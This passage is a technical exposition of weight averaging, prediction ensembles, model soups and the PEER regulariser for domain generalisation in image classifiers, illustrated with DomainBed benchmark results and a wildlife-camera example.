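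A neural network is not linear in its weights, but it is approximately linear over short distances. Let f(w) be the score that the network with weights w gives to one class on one image. Take T sets of weights w₁ to w_T with mean w̄, and write dₜ = wₜ − w̄. Expanding f around w̄ and averaging over t gives

(1/T) Σₜ f(wₜ) ≈ f(w̄) + g · (1/T) Σₜ dₜ + (1/2T) Σₜ dₜᵀH dₜ,

where g holds the first derivatives of f at w̄ and H the second derivatives. The deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the term with g vanishes. The averaged model's score therefore differs from the mean of the separate scores only by the last term, plus terms of higher order.

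The last term grows with the square of the distances between the weights. It is also large if the score curves strongly in the directions in which the weights differ. A network with two weights, a and b, and output ab shows both cases.

| Weights (a, b) | Outputs | Mean output | Output of the mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (2.2, 1.8) | 4 and 3.96 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 |

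In the first row, averaging the weights is almost the same as averaging the outputs. In the second row, two networks that compute the same function average to one that always outputs zero. Checkpoints from one run usually have much closer weights than networks trained separately from random weights. Weight averaging becomes a less reliable approximation of output averaging when training moves the weights a long way, for instance with a high learning rate or strong, changing augmentation.

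Arpit and colleagues checked the size of the last term in one run on TerraIncognita with L46 as the target. They computed it from 16 checkpoints of the run, for 1,000 target images and all ten classes. Its values were close to zero, while the scores covered a much wider range. This supports the approximation, though the check leaves out the higher-order terms. Comparing the averaged model's predictions with the averaged predictions of the 16 checkpoints would test the whole approximation.

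Averaging scores is useful because the usual classification loss is convex in the scores, so the loss of the averaged scores can't exceed the checkpoints' average loss, for both source and target images. A single checkpoint may still have a lower loss than the averaged scores, and a lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy. At L46, averaging raised target accuracy by only 0.3 points. Cha and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to flatter minima.

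The earlier account of noise suggests why starting the average early may help. In a direction that the source data do not constrain, the final weights are typically ησ√T from their starting point. The average of the weights over the whole run is typically only ησ√(T/3) away, which is 42 per cent closer than the final weights. An average over only the last fifth of the run is just 7 per cent closer. Starting early therefore keeps the averaged model nearer to its pretrained weights in these directions, which would help on a new domain if the pretrained features suit it.

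### Steadier curves

The moving average also changes more slowly as the run continues. At step 700, about half of the sets of weights in the mean (300 of 601) have been added since step 400. At step 4,800, only 6 per cent have been added since step 4,500. Two late averaged checkpoints are therefore nearly the same model, and choosing the wrong one usually makes little difference to accuracy.

Arpit and colleagues recomputed the within-run Spearman correlation between source and target accuracy for averaged models. It rose for 19 of the 22 hidden domains. The table shows the unweighted mean correlation over each benchmark's domains, followed by the lowest and highest correlations for the averaged models.

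| Benchmark | Mean, online | Mean, averaged | Lowest, averaged | Highest, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.52 (L46) | 0.90 (L100) |
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.38 (photos) | 0.62 (art) |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 (LabelMe) | 0.38 (VOC2007) |
| OfficeHome | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.74 (real-world) | 0.84 (clipart) |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 (all six) | 1.00 (all six) |

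At L38, the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.83, and on the art images of OfficeHome it rose from 0.05 to 0.80. But it fell from 0.09 to −0.38 on the photographs of PACS and from 0.30 to 0.02 on LabelMe. The only other fall was a small one on Caltech101. On VLCS as a whole, source accuracy was as poor a guide to accuracy on the unseen domain after averaging as before.

High correlations can overstate how much easier the choice has become. The mean includes early weights, so it lags behind the online model and keeps improving after the online model levels off. Both accuracies then rise together for longer, which raises the correlation, as it did in the invented run of eight checkpoints. This may be why all six DomainNet correlations reached 1.00.

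Smoothing can also produce a strong negative correlation from tiny changes. If source accuracy rises slowly while target accuracy falls slowly by a tenth of a point, the two rankings are exactly reversed. The averaged models scored 97.6 per cent on the PACS photographs, with almost no difference between runs, so a poor ranking there probably has little effect on accuracy.

Arpit and colleagues' test of different training lengths on TerraIncognita avoids some of these problems. The selected model's target accuracy varied less with training length for averaged models than for online ones, so choosing the right length matters less for a developer who averages the weights.

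### A better model or an easier choice

Averaging can raise the accuracy of the installed model in two ways. It can produce better models to choose from, or it can reduce the loss from choosing badly. Since the chosen model's accuracy is the best available accuracy minus the regret,

gain in chosen accuracy = rise in best accuracy + fall in regret.

Suppose the best online checkpoint of a run has a target accuracy of 46 per cent, but source validation selects one with 40 per cent. Among the averaged checkpoints, the best has 45 per cent, and source validation selects one with 44.5 per cent. Averaging lowers the best available accuracy by 1 point, but it reduces regret, the gap between the best checkpoint and the selected one, from 6 points to 0.5. The selected model is therefore 4.5 points more accurate.

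Published accuracies after source validation show only the total gain, and correlations don't measure regret. Still, Arpit and colleagues' ResNet-50 results for individual domains show that accuracy and correlation need not change together.

| Hidden domain | Correlation, online | Correlation, averaged | Accuracy, online | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photos | 0.09 | −0.38 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
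| VLCS LabelMe | 0.30 | 0.02 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| TerraIncognita L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 43.3 | 45.5 |
| TerraIncognita L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 40.2 | 40.5 |
| OfficeHome art | 0.05 | 0.80 | 60.5 | 66.7 |

With weight averaging, target accuracy on the PACS photographs rose by 2.8 points, but source accuracy became a worse guide to it. At L46, target accuracy hardly changed, but source accuracy became a much better guide. Separating the two gains properly would require calculating regret for both averaged and unaveraged models, which could be done from the accuracies saved during such runs.

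Averaging can produce better models even without domain shift. Arpit and colleagues pooled all the domains of a benchmark and split the images at random into training, validation and test sets. Validation accuracy should be a good guide here, because all three sets come from the same distribution. Averaging still raised test accuracy from 94.39 to 96.77 per cent on PACS, and from 77.09 to 83.56 per cent on OfficeHome. The gain on OfficeHome was larger than the 4.0 points that averaging added on its unseen domains, so much of the benefit may be unrelated to domain shift.

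### Accuracy on five benchmarks

Both teams report mean target accuracy for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They used slightly different training settings, so the table includes each team's own ERM result. SWA here uses a constant learning rate.

| Benchmark | ERM, runs for the moving average | Moving average | ERM, runs for SWAD | SWA | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.4 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
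| VLCS | 77.1 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.6 | 70.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 48.3 | 50.3 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 43.6 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 46.5 |
| Mean | 64.0 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 66.9 |

The moving average gained 2.5 points over its own baseline and SWAD gained 2.7 over its own, so the two methods are almost equally good. Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points for SWAD, but they compare it with published ERM results from models that had less training on DomainNet. SWAD's main advantage is on VLCS, the benchmark where its end rule mattered. But it has three settings to tune and needs validation two to six times as often as usual.

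The moving average was more accurate than ERM on all 22 hidden domains, with gains from 0.3 points at TerraIncognita's L46 to 6.2 on OfficeHome's art domain. Results also varied less between runs at three of the four TerraIncognita locations. The standard error fell from 1.7 to 0.6 points at L38, but rose from 0.4 to 1.5 at L43. Weight averaging works within a single run, so it can't correct for a seed or data split that leads the whole run to a poor model.

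SWAD can also be added to other training methods. It raised the mean accuracy of CORAL, which aligns the statistics of features from different source domains, from 64.5 to 67.3 per cent. With SAM, it raised the mean from 64.5 to 65.5, which is less than SWAD achieves with ERM. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the weights vary less during a run, so averaging them helps less.

The gain from averaging may depend on whether the learning rate falls during training. A high rate makes the online weights fluctuate, and lowering it reduces the fluctuation without any averaging. Kim and colleagues' baseline lowered its learning rate at epoch 24 of about 30. When they replaced this schedule with SWA, the target accuracy of a ResNet-18 on PACS rose only from 83.05 to 83.30 per cent, and the standard deviation over 20 models fell from 0.5 to 0.3 points. Their network, optimiser and training loss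 also differed from those in the DomainBed experiments, so the learning rate is only one possible reason for the small gain.

On ImageNet, averaging still improved on a baseline trained with a falling learning rate. Cha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, with a learning rate that fell throughout for the ERM baseline. For SWAD, they held the rate constant over the last fifth of training and averaged the weights from every step. SWAD raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.5 to 77.0 per cent. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in forms such as paintings, toys and sculptures, it raised accuracy from 36.7 to 38.8 per cent. A developer whose learning rate already falls to a low value might see little change in source accuracy and still gain on an unseen domain.

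Liu and colleagues applied SWAD's start and end rules to the saved checkpoints from their 2026 runs on OfficeHome, so the runs are an approximate retest of the method.

| Installed model | Target accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with the highest source accuracy | 60.85 | 2.12 |
| Checkpoint chosen by the reliability rule | 60.97 | 2.12 |
| SWAD-style average, statistics recomputed | 62.62 | 2.00 |

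On these runs, the averaged model scored 1.77 points higher than the checkpoint chosen by source validation, while the checkpoint chosen by the reliability rule scored only 0.12 points higher. But Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the averaged model also had new batch-normalisation statistics. An experimenter could separate the two effects by recomputing these statistics for the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy and testing it again.

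## Combining several training runs

Suppose the biologist has trained six models for L38, with different seeds and settings, and has averaged the weights within each run. Source accuracy is a poor guide to which of the six will do best at a new location. Instead of choosing one, she can use all six, either by combining their predictions on each photograph or by merging their weights into a single model.

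### Prediction ensembles

A *prediction ensemble* runs several models on the same input and averages their outputs. Arpit and colleagues average the raw class scores, convert the averages into probabilities and predict the most probable class. The developer still uses source validation to select a checkpoint from each run, but no longer has to choose among the runs. With six models, a poor seed or checkpoint affects only one sixth of the average.

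For log loss, the gain from combining has an exact formula. Let pₘ(c) be the probability that model m gives to class c, with M models in all. Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling gives the combined probabilities

q(c) = (1/Z) Πₘ pₘ(c)^(1/M), where Z = Σ_c Πₘ pₘ(c)^(1/M).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms for the true class y and rearranging gives

(1/M) Σₘ [−log pₘ(y)] = −log q(y) + log(1/Z).

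The left side is the members' average loss, and the first term on the right is the combined model's loss. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1 and log(1/Z) can't be negative. This last term measures how much the members disagree, and it is zero only when they all give the same probabilities.

Take a photograph of a coyote and two models that tell coyotes from bobcats.

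| Model | Probability of coyote | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| Mean of the two losses | – | 0.655 |
| Combined model | 0.663 | 0.412 |

The difference between 0.655 and 0.412 is the disagreement term, 0.243. Averaging the raw scores gives the same combined model, because a model's scores differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant for each image. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 0.6 and a loss of 0.511, which is still below the mean loss, but the formula would no longer hold exactly. Arpit and colleagues write their combined model as a plain mean of predictions. The identity they use requires averaged log-probabilities, which their actual procedure provides.

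They apply the identity to all the models that a training procedure might return. The target loss of an ensemble of all these models is the *bias*, and the models' average disagreement with it is the *variance*. A single run's expected loss is the sum of the two. A large ensemble removes most of the variance but leaves the bias.

The identity holds on unseen domains too, but it compares the ensemble with the average member, not the best one. Model A alone has a lower loss than the combination. Combining models also doesn't correct errors that all members share. If all six models give a bobcat on the new hillside a probability of 0.1, so does the ensemble.

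Combining models can lower accuracy while improving the loss. Suppose model A gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on one photograph and 0.1 on another, and model B does the reverse. Each model gets one photograph right. The combined model gives the true class only 0.29 on both and gets both wrong, although its loss is 1.24, lower than the members' mean of 1.41.

### Ensembles of six runs

Arpit and colleagues tested whether combining runs also steadies target accuracy during training. At regular intervals, they combined the current models of six runs into an ensemble and compared its target accuracy with the members' mean source accuracy at the same step. They then repeated the test using each run's averaged weights. The table shows the rank correlation between source and target accuracy, averaged over each benchmark's domains.

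| Benchmark | Ensemble of online models | Ensemble of averaged models |
|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| PACS | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| VLCS | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| OfficeHome | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| DomainNet | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Plain ensembles therefore still fluctuate in ways that source accuracy doesn't track. On TerraIncognita, their correlations ranged from 0.08 at L46 to 0.59 at L43. Averaging each member's weights before ensembling raised the correlation for 19 of the 22 hidden domains, left one unchanged, and lowered two, from 0.59 to 0.38 at L43 and from −0.12 to −0.52 on the PACS photographs. Each correlation comes from a single ensemble with about 17 readings, so its standard error is roughly 0.25 or more, and the fall at L43 could be due to chance.

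For the final accuracies, each ensemble member was selected from its own training run by validation on the source domains. An *ensemble of averages* combines six such models, each with averaged weights. All the models below are ResNet-50s.

| Benchmark | One run, averaged weights | Six runs, plain ensemble | Six runs, ensemble of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.5 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| VLCS | 78.2 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
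| OfficeHome | 70.6 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| DomainNet | 46.0 | 47.7 | 47.4 |
| Mean | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 |

A single run with averaged weights did almost as well as an ensemble of six runs without averaging, and better on TerraIncognita. On that dataset's L38 domain, the plain ensemble scored 42.6 per cent, slightly below its members' mean of 43.3, while the ensemble of weight-averaged models scored 46.5. Arpit and colleagues infer that models from one run are less diverse than models from separate runs, because a moving average includes thousands of sets of weights and would otherwise have easily beaten a six-member ensemble.

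### Merging weights from a shared start

An ensemble of six models takes six times as much computation per photograph as one model. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) avoids the extra computation by averaging the weights of separately trained models into a single model, called a *soup*. As with averaging within a run, this approximates averaging the models' outputs only if their weights are close enough together.

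Models trained from the same pretrained network usually stay close enough for their weights to be averaged, but starting from the same random weights is not enough. Wortsman and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random weights but with the data in a different order. Averaging the two networks' weights gave no better than random accuracy unless the pair had first shared part of their training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar contrast in language models. Averaging the weights of separately pretrained models gave close to random scores on standard tests, while averaging models that continued training from the same pretrained one slightly beat prediction ensembles. For separately pretrained models, the paper favored distillation, which trains one new model to imitate the ensemble.

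Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, applied the idea to DomainBed. Their networks have a pretrained body but need a new output layer for the new classes. They found that this layer must also start from the same weights in every run. These weights can be random values or come from *linear probing*, which trains the output layer alone before the runs begin. Hyperparameters may differ only mildly between runs. With extreme settings, or output layers that started from different weights, the merged model could be worse than its members.

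A developer can look for such a failure without target data by measuring source accuracy at several points on the straight line between two sets of weights. If accuracy dips sharply along the line, the pair is unsuitable for merging. Target accuracy can still dip even when source accuracy does not.

Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for when a soup does better than an ensemble. For two models in equal shares, with well-calibrated probabilities,

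soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ (1/8)(V − L″).

Here L″ is the second derivative of the loss along the line from one model to the other. V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores across classes, with each class weighted by the soup's probability for it, averaged over images. A bowl-shaped loss between the models favours the soup, and strong disagreement on images where the soup is uncertain favours the ensemble. The approximation tracked the measured differences well with the highest learning rate excluded, since that rate had moved the weights far from their start.

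### Which runs to include

A *uniform soup* averages all the runs. A *greedy soup* starts from the run with the highest source validation accuracy and tries the others in descending order, keeping each one only if adding it to the average does not lower source validation accuracy. Suppose the best run scores 91.0 per cent and averaging it with the second gives 91.4, so the second stays. If adding the third lowers the accuracy to 90.9, the procedure drops the third and tries the fourth.

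Wortsman and colleagues tried both recipes on 72 copies of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. They trained each copy further on ImageNet with different hyperparameters, then tested it on ImageNet and five shifted test sets, including sketches and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
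| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy prediction ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |

The two best single models differed by half a point on ImageNet and by four points on the shifted sets, so choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would have been risky. Every combination beat both models on the shifted sets. But for both soups and ensembles, selecting models greedily by ImageNet accuracy gave higher accuracy on ImageNet and lower accuracy on the shifted sets than combining all of them.

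Merging every run can give lower accuracy than merging a selection. On TerraIncognita, with a random output layer, Ramé and colleagues got 48.9 per cent from merging all 20 runs and 50.5 per cent from merging a greedy selection. They attribute this to a few bad runs. On PACS, where they report no such problem, merging all 20 was better, at 88.8 per cent against 87.9.

A greedy soup can also beat a single model chosen with target labels. In a test with 58 versions of ViT-G, a much larger image network, Wortsman and colleagues' greedy soup averaged 85.02 per cent on the shifted sets, compared with 84.68 for the best single model on those sets.

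### Diversity between runs

Ramé and colleagues explain the gains with a second decomposition, for squared error instead of log loss. If the M merged models come from equally good training procedures, then

expected target error = bias² + (1/M) variance + ((M − 1)/M) covariance + a term for distance.

The bias is the error of the prediction averaged over all possible runs. The variance measures how far one run's prediction deviates from that average, and the covariance measures how far two runs' predictions deviate from it in the same direction. The final term grows with the square of the distance between the members' weights and their mean.

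In an invented example, a single model with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.06 has an expected error of 0.16. If we ignore the distance term, merging 20 such models with a covariance of 0.02 gives an expected error of 0.10 + 0.003 + 0.019 = 0.122. If the covariance is 0.05, as it might be for checkpoints from a single run, the error is about 0.151. Merging more models would hardly help in the second case, because the covariance remains however many are merged.

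The measurements fit this account. With the art images of OfficeHome as the target, Ramé and colleagues compared merging up to 60 checkpoints from one good run with merging up to 60 separate runs. Accuracy started at the same level and rose in both cases, but gradually became higher with separate runs. Pairs of models from separate runs also made the same mistakes less often than pairs from the same run. Mixing runs with three different training objectives raised the accuracy of a 20-run merge on this target from 67.3 to 68.4 per cent.

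The decomposition also predicts that merging will fail when a cue changes its relation to the label, because the runs tend to learn the same wrong rule and the error is bias. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that weight averaging does not solve Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses in the target. Averaging can help when the target contains new kinds of image, because the source data then constrain the predictions less and the variance grows.

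They use the same account to dispute that flat minima explain why averaging works. On the OfficeHome art images, SAM found minima about as flat as the moving average did, yet its target accuracy was lower. Using SAM in every run of a 20-run merge lowered accuracy from 67.3 to 66.7 per cent. Checkpoints from a SAM run were also less diverse.

### How much merging adds

On DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues trained 20 runs for each hidden domain and data split. The table gives mean target accuracy over the five benchmarks for a ResNet-50. Each single model is the run with the highest source validation accuracy among the 20.

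| Model | Random output layer | Output layer from linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| Single ERM model | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Single moving average | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Greedy merge of up to 20 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Merge of all 20 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Merge of 60, from three data splits | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Merging 20 runs gained at least two points over a single ERM model but only 0.2 to 0.5 over a single moving average. Linear probing, which adds little training, improved the full merge by 0.8 points, more than the merge gained over the moving average.

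Combining runs gave smaller gains over ERM in a later test. In *High-Rate Mixout*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) combined 18 runs on the same five benchmarks, with a ResNet-50 and with ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. They compared the results with their own single-run method, which repeatedly resets random parts of the network to their pretrained values during training.

| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 |
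|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Prediction ensemble | 18 | 18 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Merged weights | 18 | 1 | 69.0 | 67.1 |
| High-rate Mixout | about 0.7 | 1 | 69.1 | 66.3 |

With the ResNet-50, the merge gained 1.2 points over ERM, but the ERM baseline was about three points higher than Ramé and colleagues' figure with a random output layer. High-rate Mixout matched the merge with a small fraction of the training. Mixout's advantage came mainly from TerraIncognita, where it scored 58.4 per cent to the merge's 55.7. The merge scored higher on PACS, VLCS and DomainNet. With the transformer, the merge also had the higher average.

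Merging may not measurably improve accuracy when the test data resemble the training data. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, averaged four seeds of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. On 743 new questions of familiar kinds, the merged model scored 0.3 points higher than the four seeds did on average, with an interval from −0.6 to +1.3. Two seeds disagreed on 9.5 per cent of all test decisions, so there was some diversity to exploit. The data were synthetic and the experiment used only one base model.

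Khan and colleagues also merged four models, each trained on extra examples of a different skill. The merged model kept 52 per cent of the gains the separate models had made on those skills, and ensembles that combined the models' predictions kept 26 to 54 per cent. A single model trained on all the examples together achieved more than 100 per cent of those gains. If this also holds for images, the biologist should train every run on all her pilot locations rather than train one model per location and merge them.

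### Costs and fair comparisons

Both ways of combining runs need the same training. Ramé and colleagues report about 20,000 GPU hours, mostly for 2,640 runs, or roughly 7.6 hours per run. At that rate, merging 60 runs for one hidden domain would take about 450 GPU hours. A developer who has searched over hyperparameters already has these runs and only needs to keep their weights, but one whose hyperparameters are settled would have to train extra runs just to combine them. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) object to this extra training and propose reweighting parts of a single trained checkpoint instead, which they report keeps much of the benefit of a soup.

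After training, a merged model needs no more storage or computation than a single model, while an ensemble must store and run all of its models. The weights of a ResNet-50 take about 100 megabytes, so an ensemble of six takes about 600 and must run six models on every photograph. This matters little if the biologist processes photographs on a computer at the end of each month, but it could matter on a battery-powered camera. However, when Wortsman and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 models that differed only in their seed, the ensemble improved calibration and the merged model did not.

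Published comparisons often give the combination more training than its baseline. Arpit and colleagues' ERM score of 64.0 is the average result of a single run, while their ensemble of averages uses six runs to reach 68.0. One run with averaged weights scores 66.5, so the other five runs add only 1.5 points of the 4.0-point gain. Ramé and colleagues' comparison is fairer because their single models also come from a search over 20 runs. Neither study tests whether a longer run or a larger network would make better use of the same computation.

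Combining runs can also make use of more data. If each of six runs sets aside a different random 20 per cent of the source images for validation, each model learns from only 80 per cent of the images, but the ensemble as a whole learns from almost all of them. This leaves no held-out set for validating the combination, which is why Ramé and colleagues could not use greedy selection when they merged 60 runs. A developer who wants to select members, or to check that a merge has worked, should set aside one validation set that no run trains on.

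## Changing the training to reduce the swings

Averaging weights and combining runs leave the training unchanged and smooth out the swings afterwards. A developer can instead change the loss or the optimiser so that the model drifts less during training. Researchers have proposed many such *regularisers* for domain generalisation, but they usually compare only the accuracy of the finished models. Cho and colleagues also measured how much target accuracy fluctuated with PEER, their regulariser for training on a single source domain.

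### How PEER works

PEER uses two copies of one network. The *proxy model*, P, learns from the augmented images. The *task model*, F, is the one the developer installs at the end. It takes no gradient steps during the main run and changes only through averaging.

1. Train F on the source images without the added augmentation, then copy its weights to P.
2. Pick a random number and strength of image transformations.
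3. Train P for ten epochs on the original images and their altered copies, with F frozen.
4. Save a snapshot of P, and set F to the mean of all the snapshots so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends, then install F.

A 200-epoch run, as on PACS, produces about 20 snapshots. After each update, P continues from its own weights, not from the mean.

Unlike an ordinary weight average, F also affects training, because P's loss includes a term that compares P's features with F's. For an image x with label y and an altered copy x̄, the loss is

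CE(P(x), y) + CE(P(x̄), y) + wB,

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and w is a weight that Cho and colleagues set to 2. The term B is calculated over a batch. F processes the original images, P processes the altered copies, and a small shared network called a projection head transforms both sets of features. Let Mᵢⱼ be the correlation, across the batch, between F's i-th output and P's j-th output. Then

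B = Σᵢ (1 − Mᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ², with j ≠ i in the second sum.

The first sum is small when P responds to an altered photograph as F responds to the original. The second is small when different outputs carry different information. The second sum's weight λ is only 0.005, but the sum has about a million terms on PACS, where the projection head has 1,024 outputs.

Such a term can help averaging. In the earlier network with weights a and b, suppose the feature is ax and the output is abx. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give the output 4x, but their mean always outputs zero. If F has the weights (2, 2) and P has drifted to (−2, −2), their features have a correlation of −1, and the first sum in B is 4. It would be 0 if P had stayed at (2, 2). The term therefore penalizes rearrangements of P's features that make averaging fail. It doesn't penalize changes of scale, but these do less harm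 here. For example, (2, 2) and (4, 1) both give 4x, and their mean gives 4.5x.

### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in steadiness

Cho and colleagues compared PEER with ERM and with random augmentation alone. They used AlexNet on PACS, a small convolutional network on Digits, and ResNet-18 on the other two benchmarks. The table shows mean target accuracy in per cent, followed by the variance of target accuracy over every tenth epoch.

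| Benchmark | ERM | Random augmentation | PEER | Variance, random augmentation | Variance, PEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 46.39 | 55.59 | 59.42 | 4.02 | 3.59 |
| Digits | 49.29 | 73.98 | 81.06 | 1.52 | 1.36 |
| OfficeHome | 53.90 | 50.01 | 60.63 | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| VLCS | 76.87 | 72.44 | 79.10 | 2.20 | 1.92 |

PEER's largest gain over random augmentation is 10.6 points, on OfficeHome. But random augmentation did worse than ERM there and on VLCS, so part of PEER's gain on those datasets only recovers accuracy lost to the augmentation. Compared with ERM, PEER gained 6.7 points on OfficeHome and 2.2 on VLCS.

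Variance fell by only 11 to 14 per cent, or about a tenth of a point in standard deviation on each benchmark. For OfficeHome, the table again uses the means of the three targets instead of the mismatched printed averages, which would give a fall of 31 per cent. Of the 13 targets across the four benchmarks, variance fell on nine, stayed the same on Caltech101 and rose on three: OfficeHome's art images (3.49 to 3.99), MNIST-M (1.04 to 1.11) and SUN09 (1.96 to 2.10).

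The reduction is surprisingly small for a model that is a running mean, since after 50 snapshots the next one contributes only 2 per cent of F's weights. Cho and colleagues also remark that simply averaging points along a run drastically reduced the fluctuation in one of their plots, with little gain in accuracy. If the variances describe F, a slow rise in its accuracy may account for much of the remaining variance. Mean total variation would not completely remove the effect of such a rise, but a list of the individual readings would show whether accuracy rose steadily or kept falling back.

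PEER also raised accuracy with larger networks but did not remove the fluctuation. With ResNet-18 on PACS, accuracy rose from 53.68 per cent under random augmentation to 63.88 under PEER, while variance fell from 6.64 to 5.68. Both variances are higher than with AlexNet. With ResNet-50 on OfficeHome, PEER cut the variance on product pictures from 4.55 to 0.81 but raised it on clipart from 2.41 to 4.41.

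Cho and colleagues also tested TerraIncognita with a ResNet-18 and a single training location. They give accuracies for this test but no variances.

| Method | L38 | L43 | L46 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.90 | 15.85 | 22.91 | 20.55 |
| Random augmentation | 36.41 | 12.80 | 20.41 | 23.21 |
| PEER | 38.94 | 15.07 | 29.09 | 27.70 |

Most of the improvement at L38 came from augmentation, and PEER was slightly less accurate than ERM at L43. All these accuracies are too low for a wildlife survey. A biologist with three pilot locations would do better to train on all of them than to apply PEER to one.

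### When averaging fails without the feature term

Cho and colleagues tested what each part of PEER contributes by removing the averaging and the feature term in turn. Without averaging, F was the latest snapshot of P.

| Training with random augmentation | PACS | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55.59 | 73.98 |
| Feature term only | 55.25 | 74.46 |
| Averaging only | 53.51 | 80.72 |
| Both | 59.42 | 81.06 |

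On Digits, averaging accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the feature term adds only 0.3 points more. On PACS, neither part helps alone, but together they raise accuracy by 3.8 points. Averaging alone lowers accuracy there by 2.1 points, although it works well in ordinary DomainBed training.

The mean accuracy across PACS targets does not show how much averaging alone helped on art, where it raised accuracy from 54.17 to 63.20 per cent, slightly above PEER's 62.66. It lowered accuracy on cartoons from 47.48 to 41.08 and on sketches from 65.11 to 56.25. Adding the feature term brought cartoons back up to 47.40 and raised sketches to 68.21.

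Cho and colleagues suggest that the snapshots had trained on such different augmented images that their weights no longer combined well. This fits the approximation behind weight averaging, in which the error grows with the square of the distance between the weights. AlexNet has no batch normalisation, so mismatched normalisation statistics cannot explain the failure. But averaging incompatible weights should produce a model that does poorly on every domain, including the source, and the averaged model did very well on art.

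As evidence, Cho and colleagues measured performance at points on the straight line between P's weights from early and late in a run. Performance at the midpoint improved more with the feature term than without it, especially on the target. But they ran this test on Digits, where averaging already worked without the term. Running it on PACS, and measuring accuracy on the source photographs as well as on each target, would show whether incompatible weights caused the failure there.

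The weight w of the feature term matters much less than whether the term is included. In a separate set of PACS runs, weights between 0.1 and 10 gave mean accuracies from 56.5 to 57.8 per cent. The interval between snapshots mattered only when it was very short. Intervals of 5, 10 and 20 epochs all gave about 57.7 per cent, but changing the augmentation and saving a snapshot every epoch gave 55.51 per cent and a variance of 4.01, almost the same as random augmentation alone.

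These runs also cast some doubt on PEER's main PACS result. With the default settings, PEER scored 57.76 per cent in these runs, 1.7 points below the 59.42 in the main comparison. If the lower figure is typical, PEER's gain over random augmentation with AlexNet is about 2.2 points rather than 3.8.

### Choosing the model without target labels

Cho and colleagues report the last model of each PEER run, which avoids choosing among checkpoints. However, they tuned PEER's hyperparameters on the target test set, which a developer without target labels could not do. In a further test on PACS, they chose models without target data, once by source validation and once with a validation set of artificially altered source images, an approach Efthymiadis and colleagues proposed in 2024.

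| Method | Main comparison | Source validation | Altered source images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.39 | 43.54 | 49.04 |
| Random augmentation | 55.59 | 48.81 | 54.90 |
| PEER | 59.42 | 57.52 | 59.29 |

With source validation, random augmentation scored 6.8 points below its result in the main comparison and PEER only 1.9 points below, so PEER's lead grew from 3.8 points to 8.7. For choosing a model, this is better evidence than the small fall in variance, because it shows how much accuracy remains after selection. However, it comes from one benchmark, and the figures have no margins of error.

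The altered images were a much better guide for all three methods. They also worked for choosing PEER's settings. Of five snapshot intervals, 20 epochs did best on the altered images, and its accuracy on the target was within 0.2 points of the best interval's. Tuning the interval on the test set therefore gained PEER very little. The altered images may have worked well because PACS domains differ in style, and image transformations can imitate a change of style more easily than a change of location.

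### A fixed teacher

F changes throughout a PEER run. A developer could instead compare the model's features with those of a trained network that stays fixed, called a *teacher*. MIRO (Cha et al., 2022) uses a pretrained network as the teacher. It trains the model to keep its features informative about the pretrained ones. The idea is that a network trained on many kinds of image already has features that suit unseen domains, and training on a few source domains can destroy those features.

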